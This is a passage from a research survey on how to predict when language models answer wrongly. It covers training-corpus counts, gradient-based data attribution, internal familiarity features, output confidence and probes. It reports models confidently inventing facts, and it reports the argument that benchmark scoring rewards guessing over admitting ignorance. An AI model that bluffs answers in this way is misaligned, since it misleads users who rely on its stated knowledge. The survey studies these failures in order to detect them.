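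A stricter version also searched for the names and the relationship as one exact phrase. It caught 77% to 81% of the marked sentences, but it made the system retrieve documents 39% to 51% more often. The researchers didn't count how many true sentences either version flagged, so neither version's specificity is known. They acknowledge false flags when the corpus uses another name for the same thing, such as "NYC" for New York City. False flags are acceptable for retrieval because an unnecessary search takes only a little time, but they would be a bigger problem if every flag sent a question to a doctor.

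### True answers without matches and false ones with many

A search can return a count of zero even when the corpus contains the fact, and the simplest reason is that the corpus words it differently. Zhong and colleagues found that infini-gram counts change with capitalization and punctuation, which is one reason they used citations instead. Adding up the counts for all known names of an entity helps, but nobody can list every way to phrase a fact. Translation is an extreme case. If only Polish websites name a director's mother, a search for the English sentence finds nothing, although a model that reads both languages might have learned the fact. Min and colleagues leave checks across languages to future work.

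A model may also know something that no single document states. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o the titles of papers, each with four lists of authors, one of them correct. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o could name almost none of the authors without the lists. But it scored 79% at choosing the right list, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect choices score 100%. These papers hardly ever appeared with their first author in the two public corpora the researchers searched. GPT-4o may have seen the papers in its own training data, or may have linked the authors to the topic through their other work. Its score fell, but stayed well above chance, when a wrong list had a real collaborator in place of an author. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the model has no relevant knowledge.

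A model can reason its way to a correct answer that has no match in its training corpus. The sum 48,317 + 26,905 = 75,222 may not appear in the corpus, but a model that has learned to add can still get it right. The relevant training examples are other sums, which a search for these numbers doesn't count. However, some apparent reasoning does have a direct match. OLMoTrace found a step from one of OLMo's solutions to a competition problem, word for word, in the data from the last stage of OLMo's training.

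False statements can have high counts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training (2026)* describes small models trained on a mixture of correct solutions and solutions that all followed the same false rule. The models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of comparisons when 80% did. A popular myth would also pass a test based on counts, because it appears many times in the training corpus.

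### When a common association wins

Frequency can also cause errors about subjects that the corpus covers well. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang et al., 2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about 211 million times in OLMo-2's corpus, and Brazil about 67 million times. Early in training, models tended to choose the name that had appeared more often. Later they favoured the name in a particular position in the question, and some then learned to compare the actual values.

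In the earliest public version of the largest OLMo-2 model, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. To test whether frequency was the cause, the researchers trained much smaller models on text that mentioned each country about equally often, and the early preference for common names became much weaker. Small models trained on ordinary text were still more accurate late in training when the right answer was the more common name. France and Brazil are both mentioned too often to be flagged as rare, so a simple count wouldn't detect this kind of error.

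Associations between particular facts may matter more than fame. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that describe a scientist and offer two similar candidates, one of whom is ruled out by a single fact. Between 2.5% and 37% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and its settings. In 36% to 80% of these errors, the model gave the right answers when asked separately about the deciding fact for each candidate. Error rates were lower when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, judged by their Wikipedia pages, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that models prefer famous names. They suggest that strong links between a person and an award or institution mislead the models, but they did not count those links in any training data.

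Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested the effect of such links directly by continuing to train three models on facts about invented people. The two people in each pair shared certain facts, but the researchers repeated one of these facts more often for one person than for the other. The more unequal the repetition, the more the models favoured the person they had seen with that fact more often, though the effect was about ten times stronger in one model than in another. A warning for such errors would have to compare how much text links the question to the wrong answer with how much links it to the right one, but someone who already knew the right answer wouldn't need the warning.

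### Text that nobody outside the company can search

Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to use a public corpus as a stand-in. Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's corpus to decide when Llama, Qwen and GPT models should look up information. Their method improved on the best competing method by 3 to 14 percentage points, including gains of 5.5 and 8.7 points for GPT-5-chat on the two collections tested. They think the substitute corpus works because large web corpora share much of their text.

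That is plausible for well-known subjects, but better answers don't show that the counts match, for the same reason that they don't give a detection rate. A count of zero is the least reliable to carry over, because a secret corpus might include licensed books or newer web pages that mention a pair of names many times even if the public corpus never does. A stand-in count is better treated as a measure of how prominent a subject is in public text. Citation counts measure prominence for scientific papers, and Zhong and colleagues checked that papers with more citations also appear more often in two public corpora. But the citation counts date from 2025 and some models' training data ends earlier, so a paper that became widely cited only recently could look better covered than it was.

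Even a developer with the full corpus would have trouble interpreting the counts, because companies now train models partly on text written by other models. If a program rewrites one encyclopaedia entry a thousand times, the count rises by a thousand, but the facts still come from one source. Rewriting also spreads any mistake in the original. *From Architecture to Output (2026)* cites evidence that training on model-written text erodes the rare parts of a distribution, so such training may further weaken support for subjects that the first model seldom wrote about.

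Counts can also miss later stages of training or understate their effect. QuCo-RAG counts only text in the pretraining corpus. OLMoTrace also searches the examples developers used afterwards to teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. These examples make up 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens it searches, or about 0.03%, so they barely change a total count even if they strongly affect the model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from scores for answers it writes during training. An index of the training files can count those answers only if the developer saves them.

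## Data attribution at the scale of language models

Data attribution could in principle avoid the main weaknesses of word counts, because it scores each training document by its estimated effect on the model's answer, whatever words the document uses. But influence functions need a separate calculation for each document, and a pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents.

### What makes the scores expensive

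An influence score combines the gradient of the model's answer, the gradient of one training document and the inverse Hessian. Each gradient contains one number per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 16 GB at two bytes per number, so the gradients of 365 million passages would take up about 5.8 million terabytes. The Hessian would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns.

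A program can recalculate the gradients for each question instead of storing them. But Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking a whole corpus this way for one question takes about as much computation as training the model. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored only a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens). This was practical only because they scored the documents for about 80 questions at once.

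### Compressed gradients

The cheapest method, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction. Researchers can also shrink the gradients with a random projection. A program multiplies every gradient by the same matrix $P$ of random numbers, which has only $k$ rows, and keeps the $k$ results. With suitable scaling, this roughly preserves the product of any two gradients $u$ and $v$:

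$$(Pu)^\top(Pv)\approx u^\top v.$$

The program can store the short versions once and reuse them for every later question, but the projection adds some noise. In the simplest kind of projection, the error for two unrelated gradients of length 1 has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.004 when $k$ is 65,536. That is small for one comparison, but among 365 million unrelated passages, about 56 would score above 0.02 by chance.

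Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built a method called TrackStar on such a projection:

1. Calculate the gradient for the passage, and divide each entry by its typical size during training so that a few large entries don't dominate.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers.
3. Reduce the weight of directions that are common to many gradients, including those that all the test questions share because they follow the same template. This step replaces the inverse Hessian.
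4. Scale the result to length 1, and multiply it by the answer's gradient after the same treatment.

The last two steps make a large difference. Chang and colleagues took 5,415 simple facts, such as the country where a college is located, and checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. Ranking by raw gradient products found such a passage for only 1.5% of the facts, because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients and rank above relevant ones. Scaling every gradient to length 1 raised this to 39.3%, and the full method reached 51.5%.

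### Kronecker-factored curvature

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps more of the Hessian's information. It treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates this block with two much smaller matrices: $A$, which describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$, which does the same for the gradients at its outputs. Together they have only two million entries, and the inverse is also cheap, because

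$$(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1},$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The approximation assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients, which isn't true in general.

EK-FAC corrects some of K-FAC's error with another pass through the data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* was the first work to use it for influence functions. The correction may not be worth the extra computation. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared the two methods on small language models, their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97. A faster Hessian approximation also leaves most of the computation, since Ruis and colleagues found that computing the documents' gradients was still the bottleneck.

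### How much text researchers have searched

Chang and colleagues searched all the training data of their 8-billion-parameter model, which consisted of 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) from the C4 web corpus. Earlier studies of models with billions of parameters had scored only small parts of the corpus. Chang and colleagues' index of compressed gradients took up 87 TB, or about 540 bytes per token, compared with 7 for the infini-gram index. At 540 bytes per token, an index of the largest OLMo model's 4.6 trillion training tokens would need about 2,500 TB.

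Two software libraries from 2026 show what ordinary research hardware can handle. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, report that one machine with eight A100 graphics processors could run gradient similarity on a 72-billion-parameter model, but EK-FAC only on models of up to 14 billion. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran both methods on a 110-billion-parameter model using four newer processors. Their library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor. It is efficient partly because it never writes out a layer's full gradient when a short list of the layer's inputs and output gradients contains the same information. But each of these runs scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, and C4 contains about 600,000 times as much text, so the results are little evidence that either library could handle a full training corpus.

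The methods that scale best are also the least accurate. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the small model GPT-2, retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data, and compared the changes in loss with each method's predictions. The correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, which follows the whole training run, 0.39 for SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments, 0.26 for EK-FAC, and 0.18 for TrackStar. MAGIC can handle larger models if the run is short. Quirke and colleagues used it on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, with only a small set of added weights trained. Removing the tenth of the tokens that scored highest for biosecurity questions raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth. But MAGIC needs the intermediate states of the training run, so outsiders can't apply it to the pretraining of a model whose developer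 published only the final version.

### Whether the top documents state the fact

BM25, a standard search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model. In the test on C4, its top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

Chang and colleagues argue that the passages which state a fact are often not the ones that affect the model most. To test this, they gave the finished model one extra training step on each of the top ten passages. The probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 2.1 percentage points with TrackStar's passages and 0.8 with BM25's. However, the test favours TrackStar because it chooses passages whose gradients point the same way as the answer's, and a training step moves the model along the passage's gradient.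 The test also measures the effect of training the finished model on a passage again, which may differ from the passage's effect during the original training.

The advantage didn't carry over to another setting either. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and tried to trace 25 sentences it generated. One training step on TrackStar's top ten passages changed the probability of a sentence by 8.9% on average, compared with 8.8% for random passages and 57% for BM25's. They didn't test TrackStar in its strongest form, because they left out the part that adapts to the questions.

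Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 of their 5 million documents for the answers to factual questions, and found them for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. These figures are low partly for reasons other than flaws in the method. The models had answered half of the questions wrongly, the larger model's questions were more obscure, and the sample may not have included the documents that mattered.

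For simple mathematical questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer in 7.4% of cases with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The top documents showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 included a document that explained the method in code or formulas, and documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others. A count of matching phrases would miss this kind of training support.

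### Removing the evidence and looking for it

None of these tests establishes which documents the model needed. Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment that comes closer:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and remove every training sentence that contains it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what remains.
3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong, since the model evidently needed the removed sentences for these.
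4. Score a sample of about 5 million sentences from the full corpus, and count how many of the top ten are among those removed.

They used GPT-2-style models and up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. For grammar, each test was a pair of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the model had to give the correct one a higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. For facts, it had to choose the right answer from a list under three different wordings. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table shows the results for the largest models:

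| Property removed | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Removed sentences in top ten, best attribution method | Word matching (BM25) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Words that need a negative ("anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in "which" questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About equal |
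| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four kinds of grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. Even having 26% of the top ten sentences mention both halves of a fact is far better than chance, since ten random sentences would almost never include one that does. But 26% is still low, given that the model demonstrably lost these facts without such sentences. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", were also common, probably because scaling every gradient to the same length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

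Many facts also survived the removal of every sentence in which the software found both names. By the table's figures, the Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts in its corpus right, and removal erased only 261 of these. The software probably missed some sentences because they used a name it didn't recognise. The model may also have picked some right answers from the list by using related text, for instance by linking a surname to a country.

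The subtraction in the ranking limits its use in a warning, because it requires knowing in advance which of two sentences is correct. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts and for two kinds of grammar, but it wasn't enough for reflexives or for words that need a negative. The subtraction also hurt BM25 on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels the word "Paris", so any sentence about France scores well.

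### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

A top-ranked document that lacks the relevant property may be an attribution error or real support of another kind. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used retraining to distinguish the two. They ranked all 2.44 million training sentences of a 67-million-parameter model by their influence on 15 grammatical constructions. For each construction, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained the model.

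Removing the 60,000 most influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 kinds of construction and all five versions of the model, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less. At most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the construction being tested, and usually far fewer did. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped the model with reflexives in sentences with a much more complicated subject.

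This is good evidence that high scores can identify useful text that no word search would find. But it concerns whole categories of grammar and large groups of sentences (60,000 sentences are 2.5% of the corpus), so it doesn't show that the top ten documents for one answer are the right ones.

### Different methods choose different documents

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model that measures similarity of meaning, or shared words. When ranking 1,000 documents, methods of the same type agreed moderately at best and methods of different types agreed very little, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing.

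Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the predictions were consistently above 75% only within a type. They take this as a sign that methods can agree on pairs of documents even when their full rankings differ. That seems too generous, because they fitted the prediction separately for each test case. This allowed it to reverse the order whenever that helped, so two methods with opposite rankings would get 100% accuracy.

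### A ranking is not an amount

If someone asked a chatbot about heart attacks in pregnant women with Nadia's clotting disorder, TrackStar's top-ten list would contain ten passages whether the corpus had thousands on the subject or none. The scores wouldn't show how many relevant passages there were either. TrackStar scales every gradient to length 1, so the best passage's score depends only on the direction of its gradient and can be the same with one relevant passage in the corpus as with 10,000.

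Raw influence scores do have a unit. Ruis and colleagues' scores estimate how much a document changes the log probability of the answer. But these scores can all be small when many documents repeat the same fact. Chang and colleagues may have seen a related effect. For facts with 100 to 1,000 mentions in the corpus, nearly 40% of the top passages stated the fact, but the share was lower for facts with more than 10,000 mentions. They suggest that a model learns very common facts early, so passages that state them later produce only small gradients. Some of these very common "facts" were also badly formed questions, which may explain part of the drop.

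In theory, the sum of the squared scores gives the variance of a prediction, which in turn gives an effective sample size. The sum requires scores for the whole corpus on their true scale, but TrackStar discards the scale. A method whose predictions have a correlation of 0.26 with the results of retraining is also a poor basis for this calculation.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found that attribution scores can be unreliable even about the direction of an effect. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most increased or decreased four models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. Rewriting the responses in these examples changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting those in random examples, so the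 scores had identified examples that mattered.

### What a missing document shows

If none of the top documents states the model's answer, the corpus may contain no document that does. The search may also have missed one because it covered only a sample of the corpus. If it covered one document in 400, a fact stated in 100 documents would have a 78% chance of being absent from the sample. Or the method may have ranked the document too low. In the test on C4, BM25 found a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of the facts and TrackStar for 51.5%, so for at least 33% of the facts such a passage existed but TrackStar left it out of the top ten. Finally, if the model worked out the answer, such as the slope of a line, no document needs to contain it.

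A document that does appear is stronger evidence, provided someone reads it. It shows that the corpus states the answer at least once, though the statement may be false.

### Attribution scores as a sign of error

None of these studies tested whether attribution scores predict which of a language model's answers are wrong. The nearest evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who used TrackStar to find the top ten passages for each of 1,592 answers their model got wrong. For 28.5% of the answers, at least one passage supported the answer. Many of these answers were acceptable though marked wrong, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key said comedian. Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information.

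These figures allow a rough estimate of how well a warning would work. If a system flagged every answer that no top-ten passage stated, it would flag 71.5% of the wrong answers and, judging by the test on 5,415 facts, about 48.5% of the correct ones. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, hardly better than the 0.60 for simple counts. The true figure could be higher, because the model didn't know many of the 5,415 facts, and passages stating a fact may be easier to find when the model has learned it. However, the warning would come from reading the passages and not from their scores, and BM25 finds passages that state the fact more often, without calculating gradients.

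Dai and colleagues also suggest using influence to test for fragility. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy most on the kinds of grammar that the model had learned least well (correlation −0.78). Sentences with "only" were an exception. The model scored 82% on them, but removing the influential sentences lowered its accuracy by 42 points more than removing random ones did, so its good score apparently depended on a narrow set of examples. They propose that a concentration of influence in a few sentences could identify such cases without retraining, but they haven't tested this. Part of the correlation may arise because a model that barely prefers the right sentence is easily switched to the wrong one, whatever its preference is based on.

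A direct test would need a model whose training corpus is public, a few thousand questions with known answers, and several ways of summarising the scores, such as their concentration or the sum of their squares. It would also need to show that the scores improve error detection beyond what is possible with the probability the model gives its own answer. That probability takes almost no compute to calculate, and it was a better sign of error than any count Zhang and colleagues tested.

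## Whether language models register their own unfamiliarity with a subject

Corpus counts and attribution scores both require the training text, which most developers keep secret. If a language model's computations contained a usable trace of how much it had learned about a subject, a warning could be based on that trace instead. Researchers have looked for it in the values the network computes internally and in its output, such as the probability it assigns to its answer.

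### Directions for known and unknown names

As a language model reads, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, its hidden state. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for patterns in these lists that depend on whether the model can recall facts about a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate a hidden state $x$ as a sum of recurring patterns, or directions:

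$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero for any one token, which makes it easier to work out what each direction responds to.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. For each direction, they compared the share of known names that activated it with the share of unknown names that did, and chose the directions that separated the two groups best across all four categories. One direction responded to Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

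To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of one direction to the hidden state while the chat version of the model was answering. In the smaller Gemma model, strengthening the "unknown" direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% on questions about unknown names, and made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing this direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

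The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The added pattern was also about twice the size of the hidden state, so natural variation in the signal may matter much less than these experiments suggest.

Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some components of the network copy facts about a name to the place where the answer begins, and the "unknown" direction reduces their attention to the name. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, so chat training seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to refusal.

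### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described such a connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They broke the model's computations into interpretable features, similar to the directions in Gemma. They then drew attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each feature raises or lowers other features and the output.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the graph, this response came from a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates whatever the question. Refusal is therefore the default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

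Boosting the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

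The same circuit can also lead the model to make up an answer and state it confidently. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. It declined without any intervention when asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson. This is a single case, from a paper that mostly presents examples where the method worked, but it shows how a familiar name can prevent an appropriate refusal.

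### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and accuracy on the same names. The study used four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, and asked them about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories, including athletes. One measure of recognition was how concentrated a layer's activity was just before the answer. If neuron $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the squared activity, the effective number of active neurons is

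$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

the same formula that converts the weights in an average into an effective sample size.

In every model and category, at least one of this measure and a related one separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95. The measures separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so the strange spelling of invented names can't be the main explanation.

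Under a strict standard of accuracy, the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest described 19. Under a more lenient standard, the figures were 6 and 33. The concentration measures did poorly at distinguishing correct descriptions of these athletes from incorrect ones. A classifier trained on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model. However, only nine athletes in that test had incorrect descriptions, and results for other models and standards were inconsistent.

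Even the results for recognition probably overstate how well a warning system would work, because it would also have to handle people the model knows only partly. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names that the model half knew, and Brzezinka compared stars with lower-league athletes.

Questions that combine several subjects are another difficulty, because a model might recognise each of Nadia's clotting disorder, pregnancy and heart attacks without having learned anything about the combination. A model can also use familiarity to answer correctly without knowing the relevant facts. Chan and colleagues found that countries mentioned more often in OLMo-2's corpus tend to be larger (correlation 0.62), so a model can often pick the larger of two countries by choosing the more familiar name.

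### Probability, agreement and stated confidence

Output signals don't require access to hidden states. The simplest is the probability of the answer. In Brzezinka's study, the spread of probability over possible first tokens separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.83, well below the scores of the internal measures.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how evenly they are spread across the groups. This measure is called semantic entropy. Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and five with different meanings give $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. In the largest Polish model, the average was 0.26 for famous athletes and 1.29 for obscure ones. Brzezinka reports that semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.87 and concludes that it did better than the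 concentration measures. But the comparison isn't fair, because that figure includes obscure and invented athletes, while the internal measures were tested only on famous ones.

When a model gives different answers to the same question, the disagreement can reveal a gap in its knowledge that it doesn't report. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

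A model's stated confidence is often the least informative signal. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy before fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.73 after fine-tuning, but by then the researchers were using a classifier to read confidence from the hidden states, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had learned to state it. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without making it a better guide to accuracy. A model may also have picked up confident phrasing from text unrelated to the question. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) proposes testing for this by comparing the influence of training text about the subject with that of training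 text about confidence.

Internal signals don't always predict whether an answer is right better than output signals do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's hidden states just before the answer separated right from wrong choices with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the model's calibrated confidence. The model abstained more often when its confidence was lower, and the study found no sign that its decisions to abstain used other information about whether the answer was right.

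### How closely the signals follow the corpus

These studies mostly judged familiarity by fame or by the model's answers. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead counted names in the training text of OLMo and GPT-J. For each of 25 relations, such as "lead singer of", they fitted a linear formula that converts the model's hidden state for a subject (John Lennon) into its hidden state for the answer (the Beatles). They then tested how reliably they could use the formula to change the model's answer to that of another subject.

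The formula's success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the corpus. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the formula worked almost perfectly for relations whose pairs appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo model.

Merullo and colleagues also used the formula's performance to estimate how often an answer appeared in the corpus. The estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, while estimates from the model's probabilities and accuracy alone were barely better than always guessing the average. But even the formula's performance was hardly better than guessing the average for estimating how often a subject and answer appeared together, which is a better indication of whether the model could have learned the fact.

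Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. The method also requires the correct answer in advance, so it is better suited to studying a secret corpus than to warning that a new question has little relevant training data.

The thresholds suggest that rare facts may leave too faint a trace for this method to detect, even when the model knows them. The larger OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a fact's frequency doesn't fully explain whether a model learns it, and that for common facts it may also matter whether the text gives a person's name or a description such as "the 47th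 president".

Output probability also follows frequency, which can make it misleading. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found correlations of 0.40 to 0.61 in the Pythia models between how improbable a word was under the model and how rare it was, with weaker correlations in larger models. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models about films, songs and basketball players, and used Wikipedia data to measure popularity. Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named someone or something more popular than the right answer. On films and songs, the models were also more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared in the same documents as the subject of the question. A high probability can therefore reflect many documents that mention the subject and the answer together without supporting the answer.

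When Ni and colleagues adjusted confidence for popularity, the average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.77 to 0.25. Their measure of how well confidence matched correctness improved less, from 77% to 84%.

Results from one model may not carry over to the next. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested name recognition in 36 models and found that appearing in the training text was necessary but far from sufficient. Newer models recognised more people in every group, including those who had been famous for decades, which the paper attributes to greater ability and willingness to commit to an answer. Outsiders can test the strongest models of late 2026 only through their output, because the developers don't release the weights needed to read hidden states.

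### Training that rewards guessing

A clear internal signal of unfamiliarity doesn't help users if the model answers anyway. Four models in Brzezinka's study declined to answer twice and hedged once across 2,520 responses about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented people.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage this behaviour. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a score. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, would score 60 if it answered "I don't know" to the rest and about 64 if it guessed. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most.

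They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50%, each wrong answer costs one point. The guessing model's score falls to 64 − 36 = 28, while the honest one still scores 60.

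Training can also make a model's output probabilities a less reliable guide to whether it is right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less well afterwards.

The argument about incentives convincingly explains why developers end up with models that guess. It doesn't show that benchmarks caused the Polish models' behaviour, which could also come from too few examples of refusal in their training.

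### Probes compared with popularity

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether an answer is right. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained one on 2,000 questions that shared no facts with the test set, and found that training on 1,000 worked almost as well.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared probes with other signals on questions about simple facts. They first divided the wrong answers into two kinds by blocking the model's access to the subject's name and measuring how much the output changed. A large change meant that a learned association had driven the error, as when a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. A small change meant that the model was guessing with little regard to the name. The table shows the AUROC for separating each kind of error from right answers:

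| Signal | Llama 3, guesses | Llama 3, associations | Mistral, guesses | Mistral, associations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The probe did best in every column. Popularity here means Wikipedia page views, a stand-in for corpus counts. For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were guesses, the kind of error that probes detect best. Min and colleagues designed QuCo-RAG on the premise that internal signals fail on rare entities. That premise looks too pessimistic for probes trained on labelled answers.

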